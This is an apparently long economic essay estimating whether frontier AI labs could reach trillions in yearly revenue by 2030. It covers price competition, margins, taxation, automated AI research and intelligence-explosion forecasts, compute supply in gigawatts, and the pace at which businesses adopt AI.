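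Open models also let the labs' customers rely less on the labs. Sacra notes that the coding company Cursor built its Composer 2.5 model on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese lab Moonshot. American hosting companies offer the newer Kimi K3 on US servers and promise to store no data, which removes one reason for businesses to avoid it.

The best models have kept their price much better. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both came out in September at $10 for input and $50 for output, five times as much as GPT-6 Sol. But three weeks after Fable 5.1 came out, Anthropic released Opus 5.5, which it says performs about as well on most tasks for 40% of the listed price. Lorica adds that models released in the six months before September brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. Customers evidently pay more for the newest models, as Amodei's argument requires, but Patel's fear that the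 premium would disappear quickly also appears to be correct.

How far the labs could cut prices depends on how much of the price is margin. Sacra cautions that comparing revenue with total computing costs doesn't give a gross margin, which should subtract only the cost of serving customers and not the cost of training. The 85% margin in Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* must leave out most of the computing bill, since Anthropic's total computing costs were 58% of third-quarter revenue. If serving customers cost only 15% of revenue, Anthropic would be charging almost seven times what it spends on serving them, which would leave a lot of room for further price cuts. Margin forecasts deserve little trust, since OpenAI and Anthropic have both fallen short of their own, according to Muppidi's *Why OpenAI, Anthropic Missed Their Own Gross Margin Forecasts*.

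### Labs that run businesses of their own

A lab that can't charge much for access to its models could use them to sell something else. The easiest step is to replace the application company. If Anthropic sold the contract-review tool itself, it would take in the law firm's $100 instead of $60. Anthropic did this with Claude Code. Amodei told Patel that it began as an internal tool and that Anthropic released it after seeing how quickly its own engineers adopted it.

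A lab that sells such products can lose some of its customers. Spellbook, a company that reviews contracts with AI, moved much of its spending on models to OpenAI after Anthropic entered its market with Claude for Legal.

A lab could go further and develop drugs or trade shares itself, keeping the advantage of its AI instead of selling it to everyone. Amodei has said that telling someone to restart a Mac may be worth a dollar, while telling a drug company which part of a molecule to move could be worth tens of millions. A lab that charges by the token earns about the same for either answer. Amodei expects some labs to charge for results, or by the hour like a worker, which would bring what they earn closer to what the answer is worth. A lab that owned the drug would collect that full value itself.

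But a drug also needs trials, factories and regulatory approval, and an AI lab has no special advantage in those. The drug's sales would have to cover them as well, so $1 billion of drug revenue would reflect far less than $1 billion of value from AI. According to Sacra, Anthropic has a life-sciences laboratory but does not separately report any significant research revenue. This kind of income is unlikely to add much by 2030 unless AI also speeds up the physical steps.

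### What governments could take

Governments would have a strong motive to claim part of the money. Individual and payroll taxes provided 84% of US federal revenue in 2024, and highly paid office workers contribute much of that. Price and Suresh find that taxes on AI profits would not make up for lost taxes on labour unless the United States roughly doubled its corporate tax rates, even if monopolists earned those profits. They suggest that policymakers consider regulation, special taxes or nationalisation if a few firms earn windfall profits.

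A tax on profits takes money from shareholders but leaves revenue unchanged, at least until the labs have less to spend on better models. Nationalisation changes who owns the revenue. A tax on each unit of AI work reduces the labs' revenue. In the example with three sellers and running costs of 10% of the wage, a tax of another 10% raises the price from 32.5% to 40% of the wage. Customers then pay $4.8 trillion, of which the government takes $1.2 trillion, and the labs' revenue falls from $4.4 trillion to $3.6 trillion. Limiting the price by law to 20% of the wage instead would reduce the labs' revenue to $3.2 trillion, though customers would get more work done.

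Even under these heavy-handed policies, the labs' revenue stays in the trillions. In the example, a government would reduce that revenue more by making it easy for others to copy the labs' models.

### The share needed for $1 trillion and $3 trillion

The table shows what share of the total gain the labs would need to capture, for several sizes of gain. The total gain is the yearly value of AI's work before subtracting what customers pay for it.

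| Value of AI's work | About the same as | Share needed for $1 trillion | Share needed for $3 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 trillion | a tenth of the world's pay for remote work | 50% | impossible |
| $5 trillion | a quarter of it | 20% | 60% |
| $10 trillion | half of it | 10% | 30% |
| $20 trillion | all of it | 5% | 15% |
| $60 trillion | the world wage bill | 1.7% | 5% |
| $120 trillion | world output today | 0.8% | 2.5% |

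In the Cournot example, AI's work is worth $7 trillion to $10 trillion a year, and three sellers capture about half of that, or more than $3 trillion. If competition pushes the price down to a running cost of 10% of the wage, their share drops to 18%, which is enough for $1 trillion but not for $3 trillion. If the running cost is 1% of the wage, their share is only 2%. At that share, the labs would earn $1 trillion a year only if AI's work were worth $50 trillion, and $3 trillion only if it were worth $150 trillion, which is more than the world now produces.

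## What would an intelligence explosion add to revenue?

A lab can charge well above its running costs only while rivals can't match its model. An intelligence explosion could widen a lab's lead within months and make AI's work both better and cheaper. But revenue might hardly change at first. Labs use the same chips to serve customers and run research, and a lab whose research is speeding up has reasons to keep its chips and best models for itself.

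### How AI could speed up AI research

AI researchers write code, choose which experiments to run and learn from the results. Coding is the easiest of these to automate. Suppose coding used to take half of researchers' time at a lab, and coding agents now let them produce eight times as much code. If their output depends equally on coding and on everything else, it rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. People still have to decide which experiments are worth running, which now limits their output.

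If AI also develops research taste, the skill of making those decisions well, the lab learns more from each experiment, which matters because chips for experiments are scarce. Once AI matches the best people at both coding and taste, it can do all the research, and the size of the research team depends on chips rather than hiring. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one frontier developer's present chips could then run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Frontier labs now employ thousands. The paper's co-authors include staff of OpenAI and Anthropic.

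According to Anthropic's own figures, cited by Chan and colleagues, AI's share of the code the company approved rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

Even full automation would not guarantee an intelligence explosion, because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Economists study this with semi-endogenous growth models, in which research drives progress but steady progress takes ever more research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply one to AI. It can be written as

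dA/dt = L^λ × A^(1−φ)

A is the efficiency of AI algorithms. If A doubles, a lab needs half as much computing power to train a model of the same ability. L is the amount of research labour. λ measures how much extra researchers help, and is below 1 if they duplicate each other's work. φ measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

While people do the research, L depends on hiring. Suppose AI does all of it on a fixed number of chips, and doubling efficiency lets those chips run twice as many AI researchers. L then grows in step with A, and the equation becomes

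growth rate of A = A^(λ−φ)

Progress speeds up if the ratio r = λ/φ is above 1. Erdil and Besiroglu put the same ratio at 0.32 for the US economy as a whole.

Suppose λ is 1 and the first doubling of efficiency takes six months. Each later doubling then takes 2^(φ−1) times as long as the one before.

| φ | r | Months for each of the first five doublings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.67 | 6, 8.5, 12, 17, 24 | 67 months |
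| 1 | 1 | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 30 months |
| 0.67 | 1.5 | 6, 4.8, 3.8, 3, 2.4 | 20 months |

In the top row, automated research slows to a low rate of progress even though no human delays it. In the bottom row, efficiency is growing ten times as fast after 26 months as at the start.

Chan and colleagues report that historical data on three areas of AI research give central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed that high and nothing else slowed the work, AI progress would be ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* reaches a similar conclusion by comparing how fast AI software improves with how fast the number of researchers has grown. But the labs' computing capacity also grew enormously over the same years. If some of the progress came from bigger experiments rather than more researchers,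 these estimates of r are too high.

AI does not yet do all the research, and a back-of-the-envelope calculation by Cunningham and colleagues suggests that its help is not yet enough for progress to keep accelerating by itself. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They calculate that each extra point would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive, and estimate that the figure has been about 9% since coding agents arrived. Over ten points, research productivity would rise 2.4-fold at 9%, compared with fourfold at 15%. They think this effect has been getting stronger.

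Toby Ord argues that economic models of this kind make runaway growth look easier than it is because they tend to ignore how long each loop takes. A frontier training run can take three months or more. If every improvement required a new run, a lab could complete the loop at most four times a year, however clever its AI researchers were. Labs can shorten the wait by improving an existing model instead of training a new one, though nobody knows how far that can go.

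### Would a shortage of chips stop it?

Millions of AI researchers would produce a huge number of ideas, and most would need testing on chips. To include this, let E be the computing capacity available for experiments and suppose it matters as much as labour:

dA/dt = (L^0.5 × E^0.5)^λ × A^(1−φ)

If E is fixed, only half of the research input grows with A. Acceleration then requires λ/2 > φ, so r has to be above 2, and the estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 are too low. If chips and researchers are harder to substitute for each other than this formula assumes, the shortage of chips limits progress even sooner.

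The standard reply is that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If the same chips can run twice as many useful experiments each time efficiency doubles, E in effect grows with A, and r again only needs to be above 1. The disagreement is therefore about which experiments are useful. If researchers can learn enough from small models, using less compute per experiment solves much of the problem. But if ideas have to be tested on models nearly as large as the latest frontier model, experiments need more compute as those models grow, and Chan and colleagues say the limited data suggest that software progress alone could not then cause an explosion. Researchers have long predicted how large models will perform from much smaller ones, which supports the standard reply, but small tests may be less informative as the gap in size grows.

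Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance that better software alone could sustain acceleration at about 50%, compared with about 65% for AI improving chip technology alone and 80% for AI expanding chip production alone. The two chip-based feedback loops are slower because they depend on factories.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin et al., 2026) combines such loops in one model. Research in one field makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these effects together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors lead to a singularity, where the model's growth becomes infinite, within six years. If full automation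 came at the start of 2028, the singularity would arrive by the start of 2034. Growth would already be unusual well before then, but the result doesn't establish how much revenue would rise by 2030.

In this model, money helps drive the acceleration. Todd makes the same point about the labs in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, where their revenue pays for more computing. A lab that stopped selling its models to concentrate on research would have to find that money elsewhere.

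### When might AI research be automated?

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, published a forecasting model in December 2025. *AI Futures Model* (2025) starts from a measure of the longest coding tasks AI can complete, based on how long the tasks take people. The measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The model extends the trend in this measure until AI can replace a lab's entire coding staff, adjusting for slower growth in computing and for AI's help with research. It then estimates how long AI needs to match the best human researcher's research taste, and how fast AI improves itself after that.

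Whether the last stage becomes explosive depends mostly on research taste. If AI's taste improves faster than good experiments get harder to find, each doubling of ability comes sooner than the last, even with no new chips. Faster coding matters less and less at this stage because the lab runs out of chips for experiments. In some simulations, the step from full research automation to superintelligence (AI far better than the best people at nearly all mental work) takes months, while in others the acceleration dies out until the lab gets more chips.

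The new model predicts full coding automation three to five years later than the group's earlier model for *AI 2027* did, largely because it predicts a smaller speed-up from AI before research is fully automated. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, adjusted the result by judgement to a median of mid-2032, with a 10% chance of mid-2027 or earlier. Lifland also gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow coding automation within a year, and a 60% chance within three years.

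A straight line between Lifland's 10% and 50% dates gives about a 22% chance of automated coding by the start of 2029. Multiplying that by the 30% chance of such a fast takeoff gives roughly a 7% chance that superintelligence arrives this way by the start of 2030. Lifland's overall probability is likely higher, because slower takeoffs could start earlier and still finish by 2030, and the conditions that bring automated coding early would also tend to speed up what follows.

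Evidence since then points to earlier dates. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that the latest data, taken at face value, imply much shorter timelines than most outside researchers, including the AI 2027 team, have projected. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts the present speed-up several months ahead of the original scenario's timeline. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves its own ability to improve AI.

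### Has the acceleration begun?

Both were responding to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the best evidence so far on whether the loop has started. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data, including data on unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

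Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because it tunes its models less to benchmarks than others do. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of it.

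Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year. That may be the most important finding for anyone expecting an intelligence explosion, but readers can't verify it.

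Redaction had already limited what the public knew about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said the speedup had not yet reached a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July carried a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

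Anthropic's safety policy sets that threshold at progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, with AI as a plausible cause. The company can meet it by either observing or expecting such progress. Anthropic announced in November that it had met the threshold based on expected progress, so the announcement doesn't establish how fast its models are improving now. Cotra reads METR's findings as showing that the company had already met the threshold based on observable progress.

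Cotra also argues that a doubling takes much more than twice the research labour. Models improve through better algorithms and more training compute. Since only the algorithms sped up, they must have improved perhaps two to three times as fast as before. If experiments matter as much as labour, algorithmic progress grows only with the square root of labour, so this speed-up takes four to nine times as much research labour. Ideas also got harder to find during the faster period, which raises the requirement to around ten times. Anthropic's employees informally report a speed-up of about twelve times. The similarity between the two figures is limited support for either, since people are poor judges of their own productivity and Cotra's estimate rests on a very simple model.

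If Anthropic's models keep improving at twice the old rate, progress will be fast but steady, and the loop would have to double the rate again before it resembled the intelligence explosion in the bottom row of the table. Cotra thinks that compounding is a reasonable default expectation and that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of 9%, against a required 15%, is evidence against compounding, though it predates METR's assessment and uses rougher data. One year of faster progress is consistent with both views. *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report by Toner, Beers and colleagues, describes the same split among specialists. Some see AI's role in research as a sign that full automation is approaching, while others see it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

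Benchmarks may also overstate what customers can buy. Much office work involves tasks whose answers are hard to check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found an earlier acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, but warned that progress on such tasks may not have sped up.

### From faster research to sales

Automating coding would affect sales almost immediately, because an AI that can replace a lab's programmers can also replace its customers' programmers. Software makes up about 2% of the US economy by Jones and Tonetti's figure, or about $620 billion a year. Research taste has fewer buyers outside the labs. Trillions in revenue would have to come from models, built by automated researchers, that can do the rest of the world's remote work, for which employers now pay about $20 trillion a year.

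Faster progress would also make a lead worth more. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate from May 2026 that open models trail the best closed ones by four months. If they stay four months behind while progress is ten times as fast, the gap in ability would equal 40 months of progress at the old rate. The leading lab could charge something close to a human wage for tasks that only its model could do. The gap would shrink if rivals learned to copy the leader faster, or if extra ability stopped mattering for most tasks.

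Cheaper AI work has a weaker effect on revenue. Suppose better algorithms let a lab's chips do ten times as much work, and the lab cuts its price until customers buy all of it. With a constant price elasticity of demand e,

new revenue = old revenue × 10^(1−1/e)

If e is 2, revenue rises 3.2-fold, taking the two leading labs from $131 billion a year to about $414 billion. They would need to sell 58 times as much work to reach $1 trillion. If e is 1 or less, the extra work brings in no extra revenue, so a lab would do better to leave chips idle or use them for research. Efficiency alone is therefore unlikely to make the targets prove far too low. The models also have to become good enough for customers to want AI for new kinds of work.

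Chips used for research can't serve customers at the same time. If Anthropic's reported 85% margin is right, serving customers takes 15 of the 58 cents it spends on computing for each dollar of revenue, or about a quarter. If it moved half of the remaining computing to customers, it could serve almost two and a half times as much work. At unchanged prices, that would raise quarterly revenue from $17 billion to more than $41 billion. If it had to cut prices to find buyers and e were 2, revenue would be about $27 billion. The margin may be based on a different definition of costs from the one in the accounts, so the split is only a rough guess.

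During an intelligence explosion, a lab would be tempted to move chips from serving customers to research. If e were 2, halving the chips that serve customers would cut its revenue by 29%, since scarcity would let it charge more for what remained. If the extra research then doubled the work each chip could do, customers would get as much as before and revenue would recover. A lab that expected this within months might well accept the loss, provided it could still pay its bills. Anthropic's huge computing commitments limit how much revenue it could give up.

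Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare ways to control the pace of automated AI research, for example by pausing particular research jobs in data centres. Such limits would delay better models but leave more chips for paying customers, so they could raise revenue in the short run.

Labs also use their newest models before selling them. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's acceleration is clear only when the data include unreleased models. Data on public models alone could fit a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. If a lab holds a model back for six months while its research runs at twice the former pace, customers are behind by what used to be a year of progress. That delays revenue but need not reduce it, unless the lab decides never to sell its strongest models.

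So far, revenue has followed the acceleration only loosely. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined run-rate grew at an annualized rate of 5.9 times from the end of 2025 to October 2026, compared with an average of 3.8 times a year in 2024 and 2025. In logarithmic terms, revenue growth sped up by a factor of about 1.3, while METR's figure for the speedup in ability at Anthropic is 1.9. Revenue growth slowed from August to October, while METR was studying Anthropic, though models that were still internal then may still bring in sales.

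### The revenue path in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes an intelligence explosion at OpenBrain, a fictional leading lab. OpenBrain's run-rate revenue reaches about $100 billion by mid-2027, while AI is taking over the lab's research. That is well short of $1 trillion and below the revenue Anthropic expects in 2028.

The forecasters reached their forecast mainly by extending OpenAI's past revenue. The company had taken in about $1 billion in 2023 and $4 billion in 2024, and they assumed that growth would slow gradually from that fourfold pace. Tripling every year from $4 billion gives $12 billion in 2025, $36 billion in 2026 and $108 billion in 2027. The forecasting company FutureSearch separately worked out a plausible mix of products that could bring in $100 billion. Two years of one company's sales are weak evidence of a trend, as critics said at the time.

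The trend has held up well anyway. OpenAI's forecast for 2026 was about $36 billion, which is on the tripling path, and Anthropic is ahead of that path. Anthropic's run-rate was $81 billion at the end of October. It would pass $100 billion in mid-December at October's growth rate, or in late January at the average rate since July, in either case about half a year before OpenBrain's does. OpenAI's run-rate was $50 billion in late November and would have to grow by about 10% a month to reach $100 billion by the end of June.

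The revenue forecast succeeded, but its success is little evidence for or against an intelligence explosion. The $100 billion came from a sales trend that would also have been consistent with AI research never speeding up. In the scenario, AI also makes algorithmic progress 50% faster by early 2026, and Cotra estimates a speed-up of two to three times for late 2026. If both numbers are roughly right, research at Anthropic has accelerated as much as *AI 2027* predicted, while the leading labs' revenue is still no larger than ordinary fast growth would produce.

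## Could compute supply or slow adoption hold the revenue back?

A lab can sell only as much work as its chips can do, and it has to order chips a year or two before it needs them. Customers also take time to change how they work once a better model is ready. Either delay could push trillions of dollars in revenue past 2030, even if AI becomes as capable as the optimists expect.

### From gigawatts to revenue

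The industry measures large-scale computing capacity by the electricity it draws. In February 2026, Amodei told Patel that the industry would build about 10 to 15 gigawatts that year and that the amount built would roughly triple each year, reaching perhaps 100 gigawatts in 2028 and 300 in 2029. He estimated that each gigawatt would cost $10 billion to $15 billion a year.

Amodei also described a simplified lab that spends $100 billion a year on computing. Half goes to research and training, and the $50 billion that serves customers supports $150 billion of revenue. Combining the two sets of numbers gives

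revenue = gigawatts × yearly cost per gigawatt × 0.5 × 3

so each gigawatt supports between $15 billion and $22.5 billion of revenue a year.

| Year | Gigawatts | Yearly cost of computing | Revenue supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10–15 | $100–225 billion | $150–340 billion |
| 2027 | 30–40 | $300–600 billion | $450–900 billion |
| 2028 | 100 | $1–1.5 trillion | $1.5–2.3 trillion |
| 2029 | 300 | $3–4.5 trillion | $4.5–6.8 trillion |

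These gigawatts are what the industry adds in a year, while revenue depends on all the capacity in operation. If construction triples annually, average operating capacity is close to the year's additions, because all earlier additions total about half of the latest year's, and the latest ones run for about half the year on average.

The estimate's revenue assumption is plausible for Anthropic but too generous for OpenAI. Amodei's example implies $1.50 of revenue per dollar spent on computing, and Anthropic earned $1.72 in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI forecast about $36 billion of revenue for the year, and OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Those figures imply 72 cents of revenue per dollar spent on computing.

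Epoch AI cites outside forecasts that each of the two labs will have 5 to 6 gigawatts of compute by the end of 2026. Their combined revenue run-rate of $131 billion would then equal $11 billion to $13 billion per gigawatt. At that rate, 100 gigawatts would support a little over $1 trillion in revenue, enough for the labs' targets to count as far too low.

Revenue per gigawatt can also change quickly. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold and the capacity to run AI agents grew almost twice as much. A gigawatt therefore does more work each year, but the price of a given level of AI performance has also fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. So far, the labs have made up for falling prices by selling more work and moving customers to better models.

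### How much capacity can the industry build?

Amodei's tripling looks too fast. The computing power of newly sold chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. Power draw grows more slowly than computing power because newer chips are more efficient. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled each year in 2024 and 2025, while its power capacity tripled. If the whole industry became more efficient at that rate, the gigawatts added would grow about 1.9-fold a year (2.5 × 3/4). The 10–15 gigawatts added in 2026 would then become 36–54 gigawatts in 2028 instead of 100.

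Existing data centres make up for much of the shortfall. Epoch AI estimates that running every AI chip sold through 2025 would take about 30 gigawatts, roughly the peak demand of New York State. Epoch multiplies each chip's rated power by 2.5 to cover cooling, networking and other equipment. The estimate is probably high, because it includes chips nobody had installed yet and assumes every chip runs at full power.

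Investment gives another way to estimate future capacity. AI companies and their suppliers are investing nearly $1 trillion a year in chips and data centres. Over the five years Amodei used to price computing contracts, a gigawatt at $10 billion to $15 billion a year comes to $50 billion to $75 billion. Some of that pays for electricity and the owner's profit. If building a gigawatt costs $60 billion, $1 trillion buys about 17 gigawatts, slightly more than Amodei expected for 2026.

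The table starts with 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025, adds 17 in 2026, and assumes that no older chips are retired. It uses Amodei's range for revenue per gigawatt.

| Growth of AI investment after 2026 | Average gigawatts in 2028 | Average gigawatts in 2030 | Revenue supported in 2030 | If frontier labs use half the capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72 | 105 | $1.6–2.4 trillion | $0.8–1.2 trillion |
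| 30% a year | 82 | 157 | $2.4–3.5 trillion | $1.2–1.8 trillion |
| 70% a year | 99 | 275 | $4.1–6.2 trillion | $2.1–3.1 trillion |

The cloud companies' investment has been growing by about 70% a year. If that continued, 100 gigawatts would be running in 2028, as Amodei expected, but capacity wouldn't reach 300 gigawatts until after 2030. Even if investment stopped growing, there could be roughly enough capacity for $1 trillion of lab revenue in 2030.

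The last column matters because much of the world's AI computing capacity is used for things other than frontier labs' work. Google and Meta use a lot of theirs to choose advertisements and posts, and cloud companies rent chips to thousands of other customers. Epoch AI estimates that the five frontier labs with the most capacity probably had less than half of the world total at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15% to 20%. Their share is growing. If the two started at 20% and their share rose by a third each year, it would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. After that, they could expand only as fast as the whole industry did.

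Compute supply is tighter in the near term. OpenAI expects "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, and Epoch AI uses 12 as an illustration. If Anthropic had as much, the two labs' combined 24 gigawatts would support $360 billion to $540 billion of revenue at Amodei's ratios. Aschenbrenner forecasts a trillion-dollar run-rate for the end of that year. To reach it almost by themselves, the two labs would have to earn about $42 billion per gigawatt, more than three times what they earn now. They could close part of the gap by taking chips away from research, but that would slow the AI progress on which the forecast relies.

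### Chips, memory and power

Money alone can't quickly increase the supply of AI chips. The chips need high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor, and advanced packaging, which joins the two. Epoch AI found that the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's supply of both in 2025. Early in the boom, AI companies could take supply from other buyers, but hardly any is left, so more now has to come from new factories. Samsung expects the memory shortage to be worse in 2027 than in 2026, according to Wccftech's *Agentic AI Pushes CPUs to Pack 400 GB of Memory*.

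Data centres also need transformers to connect to the grid. Galileo Research's *The Compute Arms Race* (2026), an investment memo, puts the wait at more than 160 weeks. A transformer ordered now would arrive in early 2030, so a site due to open before then needs either a transformer already on order or its own power generation.

The memo also cites a forecast by the property company JLL that the world's total data centre capacity will grow from 103 to 200 gigawatts by 2030. If all of that growth were for AI, AI capacity would rise from about 30 to 127 gigawatts. This is close to the table's row for no growth in investment, and far below Amodei's 300 gigawatts. An earlier forecast, AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, projected that AI would use 60 gigawatts worldwide by December 2027, which the industry would slightly exceed if it kept investing at the 2026 rate.

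Some evidence points to a compute shortage, and some to a coming glut. Sevilla (2026) found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. The hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen about 30% by May. But OpenAI's run-rate has since been flat for two months, and a lack of chips would not easily explain that if customers simply did not increase their spending.

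### How many workers could the chips replace?

Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimated how much work the new chips could do. They used forecasts of memory shipments from 2025 to 2027 to work out how many chips manufacturers could make, then multiplied by the number of agents each chip can run at once. The result is 33 million to 171 million agents using the best current models. Agents can run all 168 hours of the week, so they would supply as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper open model, the figure is about 8 billion.

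Other estimates are much lower. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) put the number at 6.8 million in March. caseymilkweed's *Compute as People* estimated about 8 million AI workers, compared with roughly 1 billion human knowledge workers. Both counted existing computing capacity, while Li and Bye counted chips due by the end of 2027, but this difference in timing explains only part of the gap.

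The limit that compute supply puts on revenue depends heavily on how much computing it takes to match one worker's output. In 2025, Epoch AI considered estimating how many AI workers OpenAI could run by dividing the company's computing capacity by that of a human brain. That gave around 100,000 workers, 500 times fewer than Epoch AI's own method. The brain comparison is a poor guide to the next few years because today's models don't process information as a brain does, and benchmarks of real agents directly measure how much computing the work takes.

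An hour of an agent's time also isn't worth the same as an hour of a person's. 01.me estimated that agents produce code and documents 10 to 100 times as fast as people. When agents have to click through ordinary office software, they are no faster than people and often slower, because they need 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps for the same task.

This difference could decide whether there are enough chips for $1 trillion of revenue. At a price of 20% of the wage and with no growth in demand, AI sellers would have to do a quarter of all remote work, or the work of about 250 million people if caseymilkweed's figure of a billion remote workers is right. By Li and Bye's count, if a fifth of the chips serve paying customers, those chips could do the work of 28 million to 140 million people at human speed, which is too few. At ten times human speed, they could do the work of 280 million or more.

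Li and Bye also calculated revenue directly. If 20% of the computing capacity served customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. But current prices are unlikely to last. If they kept falling by 47% a quarter, the same work would sell for $110 billion to $220 billion at the end of 2027. That is too pessimistic as a forecast, because the improvements that make AI cheaper also let each chip do more work, and customers tend to move to better models. However, Li and Bye warn that the supply of agents could outgrow demand.

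### How long would customers take?

Amodei thinks AI is progressing fast and also spreading fast through the economy, with the spread following the progress. In February, he had a hunch that a "country of geniuses in a data center" would exist within one to three years, and was 90% confident that it would within ten. He was less sure how soon trillions in revenue would follow. He thought it could take one or two years, or even five, though he doubted it would take that long.

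Amodei nonetheless found it hard to see how revenue could fail to reach the trillions before 2030. In Amodei's slowest plausible case, the capability arrives in 2028, when revenue is in the low hundreds of billions, and revenue takes two more years to reach the trillions. Starting from $200 billion, it would have to triple twice, to $1.8 trillion. Amodei expected revenue to grow three to ten times a year even at that size. The two leading labs' combined run-rate has grown at a yearly pace of 2.4 times since the end of July, so even this slow case needs growth to speed up again.

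The delays Amodei described are ordinary. A large company has to get approval from its lawyers, check the tool's security and set up accounts for everyone. Executives who agree to spend $50 million on coding agents still have to explain the plan to managers two levels down and roll the agents out to 3,000 developers. Start-ups skip most of this and begin months earlier. Medicines face longer delays, and even the COVID-19 vaccines took a year and a half to reach most people.

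Patel suspected that people blame slow adoption when the real problem is the models' shortcomings. An AI worker should be easier to bring into a company than a new employee, because it can read all of the firm's messages in minutes, share what it learns with other copies, and run on a model the firm has already tested. Hiring a person is riskier, yet employers do it all the time. Patel argued that if they don't rush to buy AI workers, the most likely reason is that the workers aren't good enough.

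Patel, for example, still hires people in his own business to choose good clips from interview transcripts. Models can do this text-only task, but he hires people because they get better with months of feedback. Amodei answered that models can already learn a lot from the material they are given, and he thought this would be enough for trillions in revenue even if models never learned on the job.

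Customers' slow adoption might not matter if the AI were good enough. If JPMorgan or Moderna didn't want a country of geniuses, Patel said, the geniuses could start their own companies or do AI research. This argument is persuasive for software, which a new company can write and sell within weeks, but weaker for banking or medicine, where even a company of geniuses needs licences, trials and customers' trust. The remote work in those industries is a large part of the potential market.

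AI use still has a lot of room to grow. About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau survey figures reported by Fortune in December 2026, and more than 60% of computing and publishing firms do. Gallup found that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter, but only 16% used it every day. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled.

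If every business used AI and spent as much as today's users do, the labs' combined run-rate would quadruple to about $520 billion. To reach $1 trillion, average spending would have to double as well. The real effect of wider adoption would probably be smaller, because the biggest spenders are already customers. Most of the growth would have to come from companies that give AI much more of their work.

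In McKinsey's 2026 survey, the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit stayed at 37%, and a company that sees no effect has little reason to multiply its spending. But that share doesn't measure the size of the effect. It would not change if a bank went from saving $1 million with AI to saving $100 million, and the labs' revenue has soared while the share stayed flat.

If sales were slow in 2028, Patel would conclude that AI still couldn't do the work. Amodei would think a rapid rise could still follow, because approval and installation take about as long for a large order as for a small one.

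### Why a lab that expects trillions plans for less

Patel asked Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, why the company wasn't buying far more computing capacity if he expected a country of geniuses so soon. Amodei replied with an example in which annualised revenue started at $10 billion, roughly Anthropic's level at the start of 2026, and grew tenfold a year. It would reach $100 billion at the end of 2026 and $1 trillion at the end of 2027. To be ready, the company would have to commit to $1 trillion of computing a year, or $5 trillion over a five-year contract, long before the revenue arrived.

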